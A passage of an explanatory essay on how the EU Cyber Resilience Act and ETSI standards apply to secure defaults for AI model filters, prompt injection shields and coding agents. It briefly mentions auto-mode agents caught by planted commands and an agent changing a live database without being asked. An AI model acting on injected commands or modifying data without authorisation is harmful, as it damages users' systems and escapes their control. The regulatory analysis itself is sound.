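Oddly, this means that whether the Act covers a model can depend on who sells the app. If Google sold a phone app that could not work without Gemini, Google's processing on its own servers would count as part of the product. If the paint shop sold a similar app and rented the same model, the model would fall outside the Act, because neither the shop nor anyone working for it had designed it. The shop would still be responsible for the app, but nobody would be responsible under the Act for the model's filters.

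Even within its scope, the Act covers only cybersecurity, so it might require a prompt injection shield to be on by default but is unlikely to require a hate speech filter.

In practice, though perhaps not in law, that leaves most of the responsibility with the operator. ETSI does require the provider to give operators the information they need to configure a system. Google's earlier manual page, which gave two different defaults for the same filters, would not have met that requirement. None of these texts settles whether a provider must turn on a filter for an operator who never looks at the setting.

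### A coding agent that starts without prompts

A coding agent installed on the user's computer falls under the Act if its maker supplies it commercially. The maker must then provide a secure default, but the Act does not specify whether the agent must ask the user before each action. Anthropic could argue that auto mode is more secure because it caught far more of the planted commands than people did. A regulator might answer that auto mode did much worse on ambiguous tasks.

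An agent that starts with no checks would be much harder to defend. OpenClaw comes close to this, but the requirement might not apply to it because it is free software. OpenClaw could then have the lightest duties despite having the loosest default.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers an agent's own mistakes. It requires products to protect data against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". The drafters were probably thinking of intruders, but the words also describe an agent that changes a live database without being asked. If a court read them that way, makers of agents would have a much stronger reason to restrict what an agent can do by default.

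Users who turn the checks off themselves have no duties under the Act. An employer that follows ETSI's standard would have to limit what the agent can reach on other systems, which would contain some of the damage.

### Do operators know their own risks?

Makers often argue that each operator knows its own risks best. A bank and a hobbyist face different threats, and settings that suit the bank would make the hobbyist's work needlessly difficult. Ollama's developers left other software to handle logins partly for this kind of reason. ETSI similarly lets operators choose controls according to cost and "their corporate risk tolerance".

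Critics reply that operators may lack the relevant knowledge and seldom act on it when they have it. The European Union lists users' "insufficient understanding" of security, and their lack of information about it, among the main problems the Act is meant to address. The evidence from Ollama's open servers and Microsoft's business customers mostly supports the critics.

The makers' argument is a good reason to let operators change a default, but a poor reason to start with an unsafe one. Operators that understand their risks can loosen a strict setting in a few minutes, but those that don't will probably never tighten a loose one. When operators decide how much risk to accept, they also take little account of outsiders, such as the people who receive spam from a hijacked server.

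The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is stricter with manufacturers than ETSI is with operators. Orrick reports that manufacturers may not base their risk assessments on their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. The guidance is not legally binding, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the authorities that enforce the Act will probably use it as their reference point.

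### Is there any enforcement yet?

The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement for secure defaults does not apply yet, so no regulator can have fined a company for breaking it. The US government used export controls, not a rule about defaults, when it acted against Fable 5. Nobody seems to have published a count of the companies that follow the UK code or the ETSI standard, although ETSI has a separate document on how to assess compliance.

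The first evidence may come from the Act's reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The European Union lists weaknesses in authentication as an example of such a flaw, but it is unclear whether that covers a product deliberately shipped without a login. The EU's cybersecurity agency must submit its first report on the trends by September 2028.

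From December 2027, national authorities will be able to check defaults directly. The Act provides for coordinated inspections of whole categories of products, and officials can buy the products under a false identity. Defaults should be among the easiest things to inspect, since an official only has to install the product, leave its settings unchanged and see who can connect to it.
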